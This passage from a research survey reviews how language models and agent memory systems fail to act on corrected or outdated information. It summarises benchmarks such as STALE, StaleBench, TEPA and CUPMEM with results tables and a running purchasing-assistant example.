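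People usually show the opposite pattern, in which new learning disrupts old learning more than the reverse. The human results depend on the experiment's design, though, and long practice with the older material can reverse them. The layout of the model's input may also have favoured the first values, which seem to have been grouped at the start while the latest values were scattered among older updates. Even so, the result is a reason to doubt that a model will naturally favour the most recent statement.

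Some models recalled the latest values almost as well as the first. Chattaraj and Raj summarised accuracy across all loads in a score with a maximum of about 188. OpenAI's o1 scored 186.4 for first values and 22.0 for latest ones, whereas Claude 4.5 Opus scored 178.4 and 170.3. Claude's result counts against Wang and Sun's suggestion that the weakness is inherent in the transformer, the standard design of language models. Model size explained 49% of the variation between models in recalling first values but only 6% in recalling latest ones, and the 6% was not statistically significant.

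The two studies differ on which errors models make under heavy load. Wang and Sun saw models increasingly return values that had never appeared in the input. In Chattaraj and Raj's study, 0.2% of the errors on latest values were invented values, 56.1% were earlier values from the right category, and in 42.5% the model gave no value.

A change to the model itself might help. Xie (2026), in *Learning to Forget*, trained a small network to detect when a new value supersedes an old one and reduce the attention the old one receives. Accuracy was 97.0% with ten superseded values, against less than 18% for five other methods. But the test model had only 793,000 parameters, thousands of times fewer than the models above, so it is unclear whether the method would work in a full-sized model.

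### Telling a model to ignore something

Telling a model to forget text usually works less well than removing the text from its context. Wang and Sun inserted the sentence "Forget all the previous updates to" a given category partway through a stream of updates. With 100 updates, this improved performance by less than ten points over no instruction, and the errors clustered on the values just before the instruction.

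Inserting a fake exchange among the updates worked better. It consisted of a question about the current values, a made-up reply, and a new request introducing the remaining updates. This made the earlier updates look like a finished task. Gemini 2.0 Flash then did as well after 150 updates as it did after 30 to 45 without the exchange. The drawback is that the model discounts everything before the break, including facts that still hold.

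The model's own earlier replies cause similar trouble. *The Cost of Conversation* (2026) reports tests in which models answered questions about videos as clues arrived over several turns. Telling one model, Qwen3-VL-8B, to ignore its earlier answers did not help, and its accuracy over 300 dialogues fell from 58.0% to 54.7%. For this model and two others, removing or masking the earlier answers worked about as well as having a user point out that they were wrong. An advantage of removal is that nobody needs to know which answers were wrong.

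The problem also affects models that grade other models' work. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) tested such judges by showing them a previous score for each answer, chosen at random from below the pass mark. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) summarises research on this problem and reports that judges move towards the earlier score, and that telling them to disregard it does not remove the effect. But judges often ignore a wrong reference answer, so the effect depends on the task and on how the information is presented.

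### Rejected proposals in newer models

In recent models, the closest parallel to continued influence appears when users consider a request and then reject it. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't*, adapted 414 tasks in mathematics, coding, database queries and tool use. In one example, a customer who is buying four bags suggests buying two instead, then decides to stay with four. The correct total is still $300, but a model that goes on using the rejected number will answer $150.

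Each task had four versions, all spread over several messages. One ran without interruption, and another added two harmless questions about the same requirement. In the other two, the user proposed a change, then rejected it in one version and accepted it in the other. The table shows the percentage of tasks that models completed correctly. The figures for single models are averages of the published scores for the four kinds of task, weighted by the number of tasks of each kind.

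| Model | No interruption | Harmless questions | Change rejected | Change accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of eight models | 55.4 | 51.0 | 47.4 | 49.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 48.8 | 45.7 | 30.2 | 44.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 63.0 | 60.9 | 53.9 | 59.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 61.1 | 54.1 | 58.2 | 62.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 55.8 | 55.3 | 53.6 | 50.2 |

Rejected proposals lowered average accuracy by 8.1 points. Harmless questions alone lowered it by 4.4, so only about 3.6 points can be due to the rejected content. Compared with the harmless questions, rejected proposals lowered GPT-5.6 Luna's accuracy by 7.0 points and DeepSeek V4 Flash's by 1.7. The DeepSeek drop amounts to seven tasks and could easily be chance. Claude Sonnet 5 did better after a rejected proposal than after the harmless questions, mainly because those questions hurt its coding badly. Among the three newest models in the table,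 only GPT-5.6 Luna shows a clear effect.

Two other findings support the idea that the rejected content causes some of the errors. The new errors often contained that content, and average accuracy still fell, from 91.7% to 84.2%, when the task, the proposal and the rejection all came in a single message. The model had given no earlier answer in that format, so commitment to its own words cannot explain the drop.

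A mistaken assumption can also keep shaping an answer's tone and structure after the user corrects it. Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Clarification Is Not Correction*, give the example of a user who asks for help with a memo for "tomorrow's review", which the assistant takes to mean a board meeting. The user then explains that the memo is for engineers who need to know why a launch failed. The assistant adds the technical causes but keeps the polished tone and structure meant for the board.

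Lin and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash on writing, planning and coding tasks, giving the same information in different orders. Success rates were 50.0% for Pro and 55.4% for Flash when the clarification came first, and 42.8% and 45.7% when the ambiguous request came first. They also scored how much of the abandoned interpretation remained in the final output, which was 0.125 for writing, 0.141 for planning and 0.256 for coding. Code may have scored highest because an early assumption shapes its interfaces and data structures, and later edits leave these in place. Explicitly rolling back the earlier interpretation reduced the traces. Gemini 2.5 Pro graded the outputs, including its own, so the comparisons between conditions are more trustworthy than the absolute scores.

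### Is it easier to mislead a model than to correct it?

Qu, Fu and Hu (2026), in *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, conclude that unanimous colleagues mislead language models more easily than they correct them. Four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters answered multiple-choice questions, saw the answers of six simulated colleagues and answered again. The models abandoned 15.6% of their correct answers when the colleagues disagreed among themselves and 62.9% when all six gave the same wrong answer, an increase of 47.3 percentage points. They fixed 32.7% of their wrong answers when the colleagues disagreed and 51.5% when all six were right, an increase of 18.8 points.

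Qu et al. offer two explanations for the gap besides a real asymmetry. First, the colleagues in the experiment gave answers without explanations, and a bare answer may be enough to make a model doubt itself but not enough to help it solve a problem. Second, the questions a model first got wrong were probably harder. The baseline also makes the comparison uneven. In the mixed group, three of the six colleagues already gave the right answer, and the other three each gave a different wrong one. Making the group unanimously right therefore added three votes for the right answer, while making it unanimously wrong removed three votes for the right answer and gave all six to a single wrong one.

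Comparing the final rates directly avoids the baseline problem and shrinks the gap to 11.4 percentage points (62.9% against 51.5%). The models also differed greatly. When the group was unanimous, Qwen2.5-7B gave up 95.5% of its correct answers and fixed 98.2% of its wrong ones, so it almost always followed the group, whether the group was right or wrong. Gemma-2-9B seldom changed its answers, right or wrong. The experiment shows that some small models are easy to sway, but it doesn't establish that falsehoods generally sway models more than corrections do.

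An older study gives stronger evidence that false information can mislead a model even on questions it can otherwise answer correctly. In *Unraveling Misinformation Propagation in LLM Reasoning*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) added plausible but false equations to mathematics questions. They measured accuracy only on questions that a model had previously answered correctly without the equations. Accuracy fell from 98.0% to 85.6% for GPT-4o-mini and from 96.4% to 56.7% for the 90-billion-parameter Llama 3.2.

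The models had to find the errors themselves in this test, because nobody withdrew the equations. Without instruction, they made a sound correction in 9.75% of cases. When Feng and colleagues told them to correct false information, they did so properly in 48.25% of cases, made a faulty or incomplete correction in 34.75%, and attempted none in the rest. The instruction raised Llama's accuracy to 69.1%, recovering about a third of the accuracy it had lost.

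Accuracy recovered most when a sound correction came early in the reasoning, before later steps built on the false equation. Feng and colleagues then trained GPT-4o-mini on 1,054 examples that corrected the error in the first step, which raised its accuracy on questions with false equations from 85.6% to 95.7%.

### Has anyone repeated the human experiment on models?

No published study seems to have tested a language model, or an agent with persistent memory, on the warehouse story or a new story built the same way, with all three conditions.

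Chen and colleagues have the closest design. In their uninterrupted version, the model is never told the claim. A rejected proposal corresponds to a retracted claim, and an accepted proposal to a claim still in force. Counting how often models use the proposed value in each version would directly measure how much a claim still influences them after it is retracted. But rejecting a proposal to buy two bags leaves four bags as a complete answer, while the retraction in the warehouse story leaves a gap in the explanation.

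A replication would also need a new story, since the warehouse fire is probably in models' training data. A model that recognised it might reproduce the published human result, or use what it had learned about the test to avoid the error. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) reports tests of other classic psychological effects on agents. Some effects appeared only when the prompt named the experiment, and a single sentence giving the agent a persona could erase, weaken or reverse an effect.

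## When a correction has been stored, does the agent act on it?

Agents often fail to act on a stored correction. After the purchasing assistant saves the correction "Arden passed its safety audit", the memory system may not match it to the existing entry, the search may return only the old entry, or the model may receive both and use the old one. The first two failures come from the memory system, but the third can happen without one, because old values can interfere with new ones even within a single context.

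### Recognising a change without acting on it

*STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested assistants on 400 scenarios in which a user says something and later mentions a change that makes it out of date, without saying that the earlier statement no longer holds. In one scenario, a user says they enjoy cycling to work every day and, months later, mentions breaking a leg playing basketball. An assistant planning this user's commute should now leave out the bicycle. A language model drafted the scenarios and human experts reviewed them. The two statements appeared in a conversation history of up to 150,000 tokens (about 110,000 words), most of it unrelated.

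In a direct conflict, both statements are about the same thing, as when a user who lives in Seattle mentions setting up utilities for a new apartment in Portland. In an indirect conflict, a change in one thing casts doubt on a statement about another, as the broken leg does with the cycling. The colleague's message about Arden is a direct conflict, though more explicit than any in the test.

Chao and colleagues asked three questions about each scenario. The recognition question was whether the old statement still held, for example whether the user still cycled to work. The premise question assumed that the old statement was still true, as in a request for a bike maintenance plan because the user rides every day. The action question mentioned neither the old statement nor the new one but depended on the change, as in a request for this week's commute plan. The table gives the percentage of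 correct responses. For premise questions, a correct response rejects the outdated premise. The scores for Claude Opus 4.6 come from the project's code repository, *STALE and CUP-Mem*.

| System | Recognition: direct | Recognition: indirect | Premise: direct | Premise: indirect | Action: direct | Action: indirect | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92.0 | 69.0 | 30.0 | 14.0 | 71.0 | 55.0 | 55.2 |
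| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.0 | 42.0 | 4.0 | 3.5 | 39.0 | 23.0 | 31.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 50.5 | 21.0 | 10.0 | 9.0 | 42.5 | 36.5 | 28.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 35.0 | 9.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 29.0 | 17.0 | 15.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 30.0 | 9.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 11.0 | 1.5 | 8.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini with LightMem | 52.5 | 21.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 23.5 | 7.5 | 17.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini with Mem0 | 17.0 | 3.5 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 22.0 | 6.5 | 8.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini with CUPMEM | 91.0 | 89.0 | 78.0 | 75.0 | 32.0 | 43.0 | 68.0 |

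The first five models had the conversation history in their context, so they didn't have to search for the change. On direct conflicts, Gemini 3.1 Pro recognised 92% of the changes but acted on only 71%. In at least 21% of these scenarios, it could report the change when asked but still gave advice that ignored it. It rejected the outdated premise only 30% of the time.

In some of the premise failures, the model may simply be following the request rather than missing the change. Someone who asks for a bicycle maintenance plan may have a reason to want one. That explanation doesn't apply to the action questions. Models also don't always recognise a change more often than they act on it. On indirect conflicts, Claude Opus 4.6 gave suitable advice in 36.5% of scenarios but recognised the change in only 21%, so a model can do either without the other.

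Chao and colleagues also measured attention in two Qwen models. While processing the later conversation, the models attended little to the earlier one, so there was little sign that they reconciled the two before a question arrived. Correct action answers tended to go with more attention to the later conversation relative to the earlier one. This is only a correlation, but it is consistent with the models choosing between the two versions separately for each question, which would make the choice depend on the question's wording.

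### Where LightMem loses the change

LightMem did best among the existing memory systems tested, and Chao and colleagues traced its failures through the write, search and answer stages. When the later statement arrived, LightMem retrieved the three most similar entries, which included the outdated one in 60.5% of cases. But it flagged only 3.3% of these outdated entries as needing an update. Multiplying the two rates shows that LightMem found and updated the old entry in about 2% of scenarios. In nearly all the others, the old entry remained in effect.

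| When LightMem answered | Recognition | Premise | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search returned the new evidence | 77.5% | 77.5% | 67.8% |
| Old evidence ranked first | 88.2% | 84.5% | 25.5% |
| New evidence ranked first | 5.2% | 7.5% | 20.2% |
| Answer was wrong although search returned the new evidence | 56.1% | 99.0% | 78.6% |

Combining these figures with LightMem's overall scores shows that search had returned the new evidence for 69% of the wrong recognition answers, 77% of the wrong premise answers and 63% of the wrong action answers. Most of the errors therefore appeared when the reader used the search results. But the reader had to choose between two versions because the write step had left both in force, so these errors may be easier to fix at an earlier step.

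Better ranking alone would not have been enough. Action questions don't mention the old statement, so the old evidence ranked first much less often. But even when the reader had the new evidence, it failed 78.6% of the time. GPT-4o-mini is also a weak reader for this task, scoring 8.7% without any memory system.

### Deciding when the news arrives

Chao and colleagues built a prototype, CUPMEM, that resolves conflicts at write time. It files entries under fixed categories, such as health, location and routine. After each conversation, it extracts possible changes and gathers the entries they might affect. These include entries in the same category, entries in other categories that the change could disturb, and a few from a general search. If a user moves house, for instance, CUPMEM checks its entries about commuting.

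A language model then gives each of these entries one of four verdicts: keep it, mark it stale, replace it, or mark the matter as unknown. When answering a question, the reader treats active entries as current facts and stale ones as history. If a matter is unknown, CUPMEM stops the reader from falling back on the old value. If the colleague had only withdrawn the claim about Arden's audit, the right verdict would be "unknown", much like a belief that is "out" in Doyle's truth maintenance system.

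CUPMEM raised GPT-4o-mini's overall score from 8.7% to 68.0%. The largest gain was on premise questions, where it scored 78% on direct conflicts and 75% on indirect ones. On action questions it scored only 32% and 43%, well below Gemini 3.1 Pro working from the raw history. The category scheme also limits the system to matters its designers foresaw. Chao and colleagues fixed the scheme before the evaluation and built it separately from the list of topics used to write the scenarios, but a purchasing assistant would need a new scheme for suppliers, audits and contracts. CUPMEM cost about $0.37 per scenario to run, compared with $0.02 for LightMem.

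The low action scores may have come from the model reading the memory. In *TRACE*, Xiong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran CUPMEM with a larger model, Qwen3.5-122B, on 60 indirect conflicts, recast so that an agent leaves a team and returns after its teammates have changed things. CUPMEM, which checks every piece of news against the store as it arrives, scored 80.6% overall and 75% on the action questions. The paper's own method, also called TRACE, checks an agent's entries when the agent returns. It scored 58.9% overall with a quarter of CUPMEM's tokens, while three simpler methods scored between 30% and 33% with about a ninth.

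### Do later models do better?

A later test suggests that a newer model handles these changes fairly well when it can read the whole conversation, but less well when it relies on a memory system. *HEAMS* (Goel, Lavoie and colleagues, 2026) ran all 400 scenarios with GPT-5.6 Luna, with reasoning turned off. The model answered 69.8% of the questions correctly with the whole history in its context. With four memory systems, it scored 56.5% (HippoRAG 2), 56.2% (MilaMem), 48.3% (Mem0) and 36.4% (Letta). Since the same model answered the questions each time, the loss of 13 to 33 points must come from what the systems stored and retrieved.

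These scores aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones, because Goel and colleagues used a different grading prompt and grader. Putting everything in the context isn't a general remedy either. It used about 238,000 tokens per question, compared with 3,400 to 6,900 for the memory systems. On a separate test with much longer conversations, it scored about 30%, while the memory systems scored 44% to 60%.

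Accuracy still depends heavily on which model reads the memory. On the indirect conflicts, TRACE scored 88.8% with Gemini 3 Flash, 54.4% with DeepSeek V4 Flash and 52.3% with Qwen3.5-122B. None of these studies covers the strongest models of late 2026, which may do even better.

### Why search can't prefer the current version

Most memory systems search by similarity. They turn each entry and each question into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then return the entries whose numbers are closest to the question's. Murshed (2026), in *StaleBench*, explains why this fails when a fact has changed. Suppose the store holds "Peter Sagan plays for Bora-Hansgrohe" and a later entry, "Peter Sagan plays for TotalEnergies". The question "Which team does Peter Sagan play for now?" names the cyclist but not the team, so it matches both entries about equally well, and the similarity score doesn't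 indicate which one is current.

Murshed measured the problem on 892 facts from Wikidata that changed between 2010 and 2020, such as people's teams, employers and offices. The system received each fact's versions in chronological order, then a question about the current one. On the 468 facts kept for testing, similarity search ranked an outdated version first 53.0% of the time and the current one first 46.4% of the time. A standard keyword search did slightly worse, ranking an outdated version first 59.2% of the time.

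Sorting by date is a simple repair, but it is much less reliable for facts with more than two versions. When Murshed took the two closest entries and put the newer one first, the current version came top 92.5% of the time. Most of these facts had only two versions, and among those with three or more the figure was 53.3%, because the two closest entries could both be outdated.

Sorting by date also removes nothing, and contamination in the top five results stayed at 97.4%. Its effect on accuracy depended on the model reading the results. GLM-4.6 improved from 61.1% to 67.7% correct after sorting, while Qwen2.5-14B fell from 55.8% to 32.9%. When Murshed gave Qwen the same entries in reverse order, sorting raised its accuracy by 13.9 points instead of lowering it by 22.9. Qwen apparently favoured whichever entry came last, and the original sort had put the newest entry first.

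### The same first result, but different answers

To isolate the effect of contamination, Murshed compared two policies that both identify who a question is about and rank the entries on that subject by date. One keeps every version of a fact, while the other overwrites the old version when a new one arrives. Both policies returned the same first entry for each of the 468 questions, so any difference in the answers had to come from the entries in second to fifth place.

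| Policy | Current version first | Both versions in top five | Qwen2.5-14B correct | GLM-4.6 correct | Qwen, dates shown | GLM, dates shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity only | 46.4% | 97.4% | 55.8% | 61.1% | 95.9% | 95.7% |
| Similarity, then date | 92.5% | 97.4% | 32.9% | 67.7% | 95.7% | 94.4% |
| Match the subject, keep all versions | 98.9% | 99.8% | 32.7% | 68.4% | 98.3% | 95.7% |
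| Match the subject, overwrite | 98.9% | 0.0% | 98.3% | 97.9% | 98.3% | 97.2% |

Without dates, the two policies were 65.6 points apart with Qwen and 29.5 points apart with GLM. A developer who checked only whether the current version ranked first would have rated the policies equal. A developer who checked whether it appeared anywhere in the top five would have rated the contaminated policy higher, because a store that keeps everything always contains the current version.

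Showing the reader each entry's year is a very easy fix, and it almost closed the gap. In the Arden case, the reader would have to guess far less if the entries were "March: Arden failed its safety audit" and "July: Arden passed its safety audit." But the dates have to be available and correct. When Murshed shuffled the dates, sorting by date put the current version first only 48.4% of the time, about as often as plain similarity search.

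### Overwriting depends on matching

A system can overwrite an old entry only if it recognises that the new statement is about the same fact. This is easy when every statement repeats the full name, but people usually shorten names after the first mention. Murshed therefore repeated the test with later statements that said, for example, "Ebrard" instead of "Marcelo Ebrard". A policy that overwrote the nearest entry above a similarity threshold put the current version first 85.9% of the time with full names, but only 51.3% of the time with short names. For a policy that looked for exact full names, the rate fell from 97.2% to 16.9%.

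A complete list of alternative names brought the score with short names back up to 77.6%, and using the list to interpret the question as well raised it to 91.2%. A language model without such a list did worse. Murshed showed GLM-4.6 the four most similar entries for each new statement and asked which, if any, concerned the same fact. The current version then came first 84.6% of the time with full names and 45.9% with short ones. The right entry was among the four 97.0% and 86.1% of the time, respectively, but GLM often did not link it to the new statement. LightMem made a similar error when it found old entries but left them unchanged.

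A looser rule creates the opposite risk. With short names, the matcher that had the full list sometimes filed statements about different facts together. If the system then overwrites the existing entry, it destroys correct information. The purchasing assistant's trouble began with a confusion between Alder and Arden.

Overwriting also assumes that updates arrive in order. When Murshed made the old version of half the facts arrive after the current one, the exact-name policy's score fell from 97.2% to 48.6%. Only the outdated entry remained for those facts, so the reader had no conflicting entry to reveal the error. The purchasing assistant could cause the same problem if it reread its old digest after the correction and changed "passed" back to "failed". Overwriting only when the new statement had a later date kept the score at 97.2%, but for the assistant this date has to be the digest's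 own, not the date it was reread.

### What deployed systems do with old entries

Murshed also tested three deployed memory systems and a reconstruction of ERASE, a published method, on 150 of the facts with full names. Qwen2.5-14B answered from each system's top five results, without dates.

| System | What happens to the outdated entry | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Plain similarity search | It stays | 57.3% |
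| Mem0, version 2.0.11 | It stays, and the new fact becomes another entry | 62.7% |
| Mem0, version 0.1.118 | A language model may update or delete it | 72.0% |
| Graphiti | The system marks it invalid, but the default search still returns it | 59.3% |
| Graphiti, valid entries ranked first | The same, but the search puts it below valid entries | 89.3% |
| LangMem, with Qwen deciding | The system updates it in place | 83.3% |
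| ERASE, with GLM-4.6 deciding | A language model rewrites or deletes it | 98.0% |

Graphiti is the clearest example of a system that stores a correction but doesn't use it when searching. It marked old entries invalid 157 times, compared with 179 actual changes, but its default search ignored those marks. For 96 of the 150 questions, the search ranked an invalid entry above a valid one. Using the marks in the search raised accuracy by 30 points without another call to a language model.

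The newer version of Mem0 normally adds entries without deciding whether to update or delete existing ones. It turned 329 statements into 857 entries and replaced none. The older version did make updates, but when Qwen made the decisions, it sometimes marked an entry as updated without changing its text. For 84 of the 150 questions, it returned such an entry with the outdated value still in place. An "updated" event in the log is therefore poor evidence that a correction took effect.

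The outcome also depended on which model made the decisions. With GLM-4.6 instead of Qwen, LangMem tended to write short histories that contained both the old and the new value, and the reader's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 61.3%. ERASE did worse with Qwen. It sometimes deleted facts about people the new statement did not mention, and for 13.3% of the facts no version appeared in the results. These comparisons rest on one reader and 150 facts, so the specific failures are more informative than the ranking.

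### What explicit revocation adds

Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *TEPA*, tested a memory that takes an entry out of use once evidence builds up against it. Each entry has a key, which identifies what it is about, and a value. TEPA counts how often later evidence supports the value (s) and how often it conflicts (f), and estimates the probability that the entry is still valid:

q = (s + 1) / (s + f + 2)

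TEPA revokes an entry when q drops below 0.3 after at least five observations. Under this rule alone, an entry with ten confirmations would survive until the 25th contradiction, when q reaches 11/37. A second rule therefore revokes an entry when its recent success rate, based on at least three outcomes, falls below 0.34. Revoked entries move to an archive that ordinary searches skip, so TEPA keeps the history and can restore an entry that becomes valid again.

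In the main test, an agent learned which tool worked for a kind of task, and then a different tool became the right one. During this reversal, an agent that kept all its entries, including the outdated ones, succeeded only 21.0% of the time, compared with 30.9% for an agent without memory. TEPA succeeded 95.0% of the time, but only 21.1% with revocation switched off. A version with real data files gave almost the same results. These tests used simple programs in place of a language model, so they show how bad entries affect an agent that trusts its memory, but not how much a language model would trust it.

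Overwriting also scored 21.0%, because in this test it saved a new value only after a success. An agent that kept choosing the old tool had no success to save, just as an assistant that orders nothing from Arden receives no good deliveries to record. TEPA avoided this problem in the test because it also counted failures. Counting failures wouldn't help the purchasing assistant, since avoiding Arden produces no failed orders.

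Revocation has no such advantage when new facts are stated in plain words. The MemoryAgentBench tests include streams of facts in which later ones replace earlier ones. On 300 questions that needed only one fact each, TEPA and simple overwriting both scored 89.0%, compared with 58.3% for a memory that kept everything. TEPA's score fell to 68.0% when the stream was about five times as long, and to zero at about 262,000 tokens. On questions that required combining several facts, it scored 4.0%. Removing outdated entries doesn't help if the model answering the question never receives the correct ones.

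Keeping everything doesn't always hurt, either. In *StateFuse* (2026), a raw log, a store with only the latest value and two stores that kept conflicting values all scored 97.5% on 282 questions with conflicting facts from the same benchmark. But when an agent could verify a fact before acting, it acted confidently on a wrong value 40% of the time if it saw only the latest value, and never if it could see that there was a conflict. Designers therefore have reason to hide values that are certainly outdated and show those that are still in dispute.

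### Do these results apply to claims that were never true?

Nearly all of these tests concern facts that changed, and Murshed explicitly excludes cases where someone retracts an earlier statement as wrong. The mechanical failures should affect retractions too. Similarity search can't distinguish whether "Arden failed its safety audit" is outdated or was always false, and a matcher that misses a change of team could just as easily miss a correction.

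A memory system may recognise an explicit correction, in which the user names the false entry and says it was wrong, more easily than a hint like the one about a broken leg. STALE doesn't test explicit corrections, because Chao and colleagues excluded every scenario in which the user announced that the old statement no longer held. Xiong and colleagues found that TRACE's extra checks gave no consistent benefit on Memora, a test in which updates state outright what they replace.

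Dates are less useful for false claims than for facts that change. The latest version of a changed fact is normally the right one, but a false claim can be newer than the truth, and its date shows only when someone made it. Even when the correction comes last, a reader that sees "March: failed" and "July: passed" will probably conclude that Arden failed one audit and passed another. It would answer correctly that Arden has passed, but might still tell a manager that the firm once failed an audit, or hold that failure against Arden in a close decision. StaleBench could not detect this error because its questions concern only the current value.

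A bare retraction poses a further problem because it gives no new value to replace the old one. The closest tests measure whether agents can delete or undo something. Goel and colleagues tested 100 requests to forget a fact, counting a success only if the agent answered correctly about the fact before the request and withheld it afterwards. MilaMem succeeded in 47% of cases, Letta in 19% and three other set-ups in none, partly because those three could not carry out requests made in ordinary language. Requests to change a fact succeeded at most 3.7% of the time, but the scored questions were about other facts that depended on the changed one, so this figure mainly reflects how systems handle derived entries. *EvalMem* (2026) reports 47.3% accuracy on rollbacks, the hardest group of questions in its test of changing facts.

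Residual influence can't be calculated from the available results. The measure requires comparisons with an agent that was never told the error and with one that was told it but never received a retraction, and STALE and StaleBench include neither. The test by Zhou and colleagues includes an agent without memory, but it doesn't use a language model. The tests also end once the system answers. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) points out that they show that systems mishandle outdated and contested information, but not whether a system can recover after acting on it.

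## Why do conclusions drawn from a false entry survive its correction?

A conclusion can remain in memory after the claim behind it is corrected because the agent stores it as a separate entry. Correcting the audit entry leaves "Avoid Arden" and the monthly supplier review in force unless the memory system can trace them to the audit claim and rechecks them.

### How the claim about Arden travels

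The monthly review mentions Arden, so someone checking for damage could find it. Other derived entries are harder to find. Suppose a manager once asked which packaging firms the company could use, and the assistant saved its answer for reuse. The answer lists three other firms and mentions neither Arden nor the audit. Suppose the assistant also saved a reordering routine that asks the same three firms for quotes. In both entries, the only trace of the false claim is Arden's absence, so a search for "Arden" would find neither.

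Details also pass easily from one entry to the next. In *Forget the Lineage*, Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane (2026) planted 71 invented secrets, such as door codes, in long conversations and had a 7-billion-parameter model write summaries and facts from each session. Sixty of the 71 appeared verbatim in at least one of these derived entries. Chat histories have the same problem. In an example from *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (2026), a user deletes the messages that revealed a location, but anyone could still work it out from later messages.

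### What one outdated conclusion costs

*When Does a Memory Descendant Need Repair?* (Chae, Luo and colleagues, November 2026) measured the damage in 50 simulations of a supply-chain assistant. The assistant received 24 facts about invented companies, ports and warehouses, six of them false. It answered yes-or-no questions by applying stated rules to these facts, stored its answers, and used some of them to reach further answers. The simulation replaced each false fact 20 steps after it arrived. The reader was either GPT-5.6 Luna or a DeepSeek Flash model.

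The main comparison used 462 questions asked after a correction, when the memory store still held an outdated conclusion. Accuracy was 0.907 with the conclusion present and 0.996 with it removed, a difference of 8.9 percentage points (95% interval 5.7 to 12.3). Replacing it with an unrelated statement of the same form and length raised accuracy to 0.991, so the harm came from the conclusion's content, not the extra text.

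The models almost always answered correctly without the outdated conclusion, so the rest of their context must have contained enough information to do so. When the conclusion was present, they still answered wrongly in about one case in eleven. The false claim itself misled Johnson and Seifert's readers, but here an old conclusion was enough to mislead the models after the claim was gone.

Delaying the correction made the problem worse, because the agent had drawn more conclusions from the error by then. After a 20-step delay, correcting only the false entry left 0.22 more wrong answers per run with Luna, and 0.14 more with DeepSeek, than also repairing everything derived from it.

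### Derived, changed or wrong

A correction doesn't make every derived entry wrong, so Chae and colleagues distinguish three sets. The structural descendants are all the entries derived from the corrected source, directly or through other entries. The update-sensitive descendants are those whose right answer changes. The stale stored descendants are those whose stored answer is now wrong. If F(X) is the right answer given the source facts X, X⁻ and X⁺ are the facts before and after the correction, and y is the stored answer, the last two sets are

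update-sensitive: F(X⁻) ≠ F(X⁺)

stale: y ≠ F(X⁺)

Both are subsets of the first, but neither contains the other, because the agent may have made a mistake when it wrote the entry. The table shows four conclusions the purchasing assistant might have drawn while it believed Arden had failed its audit.

| Stored conclusion | Rule and circumstances | Derived from the audit claim | Right answer changes | Now wrong |
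|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid Arden | Avoid firms that failed an audit or delivered late three times; Arden did deliver late three times | Yes | No | No |
| Arden can't supply food packaging | Requires a passed audit | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Arden can't have a long contract | Requires two of three: passed audit, stable prices, valid insurance; Arden had the last two, but the assistant miscounted | Yes | No | Yes |
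| Arden can join the preferred-supplier scheme | Requires a passed audit; the assistant overlooked the supposed failure | Yes | Yes | No |

In the simulations, only about a quarter of the derived entries needed repair. With DeepSeek as the reader, there were 2,630 pairs of a correction and an entry derived from the corrected fact. The correction changed the right answer in 682 pairs, and the entries in those same pairs were now wrong, because DeepSeek had made no mistakes when writing them. Luna made a few mistakes, so the pairs where the right answer changed and the pairs where the entry was now wrong differed in 35 cases.

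### How half the links can be enough

To repair the right entries, a memory system needs links from each conclusion to the entries behind it. The links only need to cover a certificate, which is a subset of those entries that guarantees the conclusion whatever the others turn out to be.

The rule in the first row of the table has the form "A or B". The assistant believes that Arden failed its audit and that it delivered late three times, and either belief alone is enough to justify "Avoid Arden". If the assistant linked the advice only to the deliveries, correcting the audit entry leaves the advice unchanged, which is right because the advice still holds. If it linked the advice only to the audit, the correction makes it check the advice again. It then finds the late deliveries, keeps the advice and links it to them.

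Now suppose the rule is to avoid any firm with at least two of four problems: a failed audit, repeated late deliveries, a sudden price rise and lapsed insurance. The assistant believes that Arden has the first two and not the others. Those two together are a certificate, so it can leave out the links to price and insurance, half of the total. If the insurance lapses later, Arden has three problems instead of two and the advice stands. If the audit claim turns out to be false, the recorded link leads to "Avoid Arden", and the assistant recounts, finds one problem and drops the advice. (A conclusion that Arden is acceptable needs a larger certificate, made up of three absent problems. With only two known to be absent, it could still have the other two.)

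Recording only the facts whose correction would by itself change the answer would be a mistake. Suppose Arden's insurance had already lapsed, giving it three problems. No single correction would then change the advice, so the assistant would record no links. If the audit were corrected, two problems would remain and the advice would still be right. If the deliveries were then corrected too, only one problem would remain, but nothing would prompt the assistant to revisit the advice. A certificate consisting of the audit and the deliveries avoids this. Correcting the audit triggers a recount that records the deliveries and the insurance as the new certificate, and correcting the deliveries then triggers another recount.

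Chae and colleagues compared several ways of choosing links, each time recomputing every entry that the links reached. In one method, they gave a language model each conclusion, its rule and the available entries, and the model picked the entries that materially supported the conclusion. Ranges in the table cover the two readers.

| Links recorded | Share of true links kept | Wrong entries reached | Entries recomputed per run | Final errors per run |
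|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 100% | 10.8 | 0.00–0.02 |
| Chosen by DeepSeek | 69% | 97–100% | 6.0 | 0.00–0.05 |
| Smallest certificate | 55–56% | 98–100% | 4.6–4.7 | 0.00–0.04 |
| Only facts that would change the answer alone | 43% | 83% | 2.7–2.8 | 0.12–0.14 |
| Random, matched to DeepSeek's choice | 71–72% | 64–66% | 6.6–6.7 | 0.19–0.21 |
| No repair | – | – | 0 | 0.47–0.53 |

The random links matched the model's links in number and accuracy at each entry, but they missed about a third of the wrong entries. On five-step chains, the model's links reached only half of all derived entries but at least 95% of the wrong ones.

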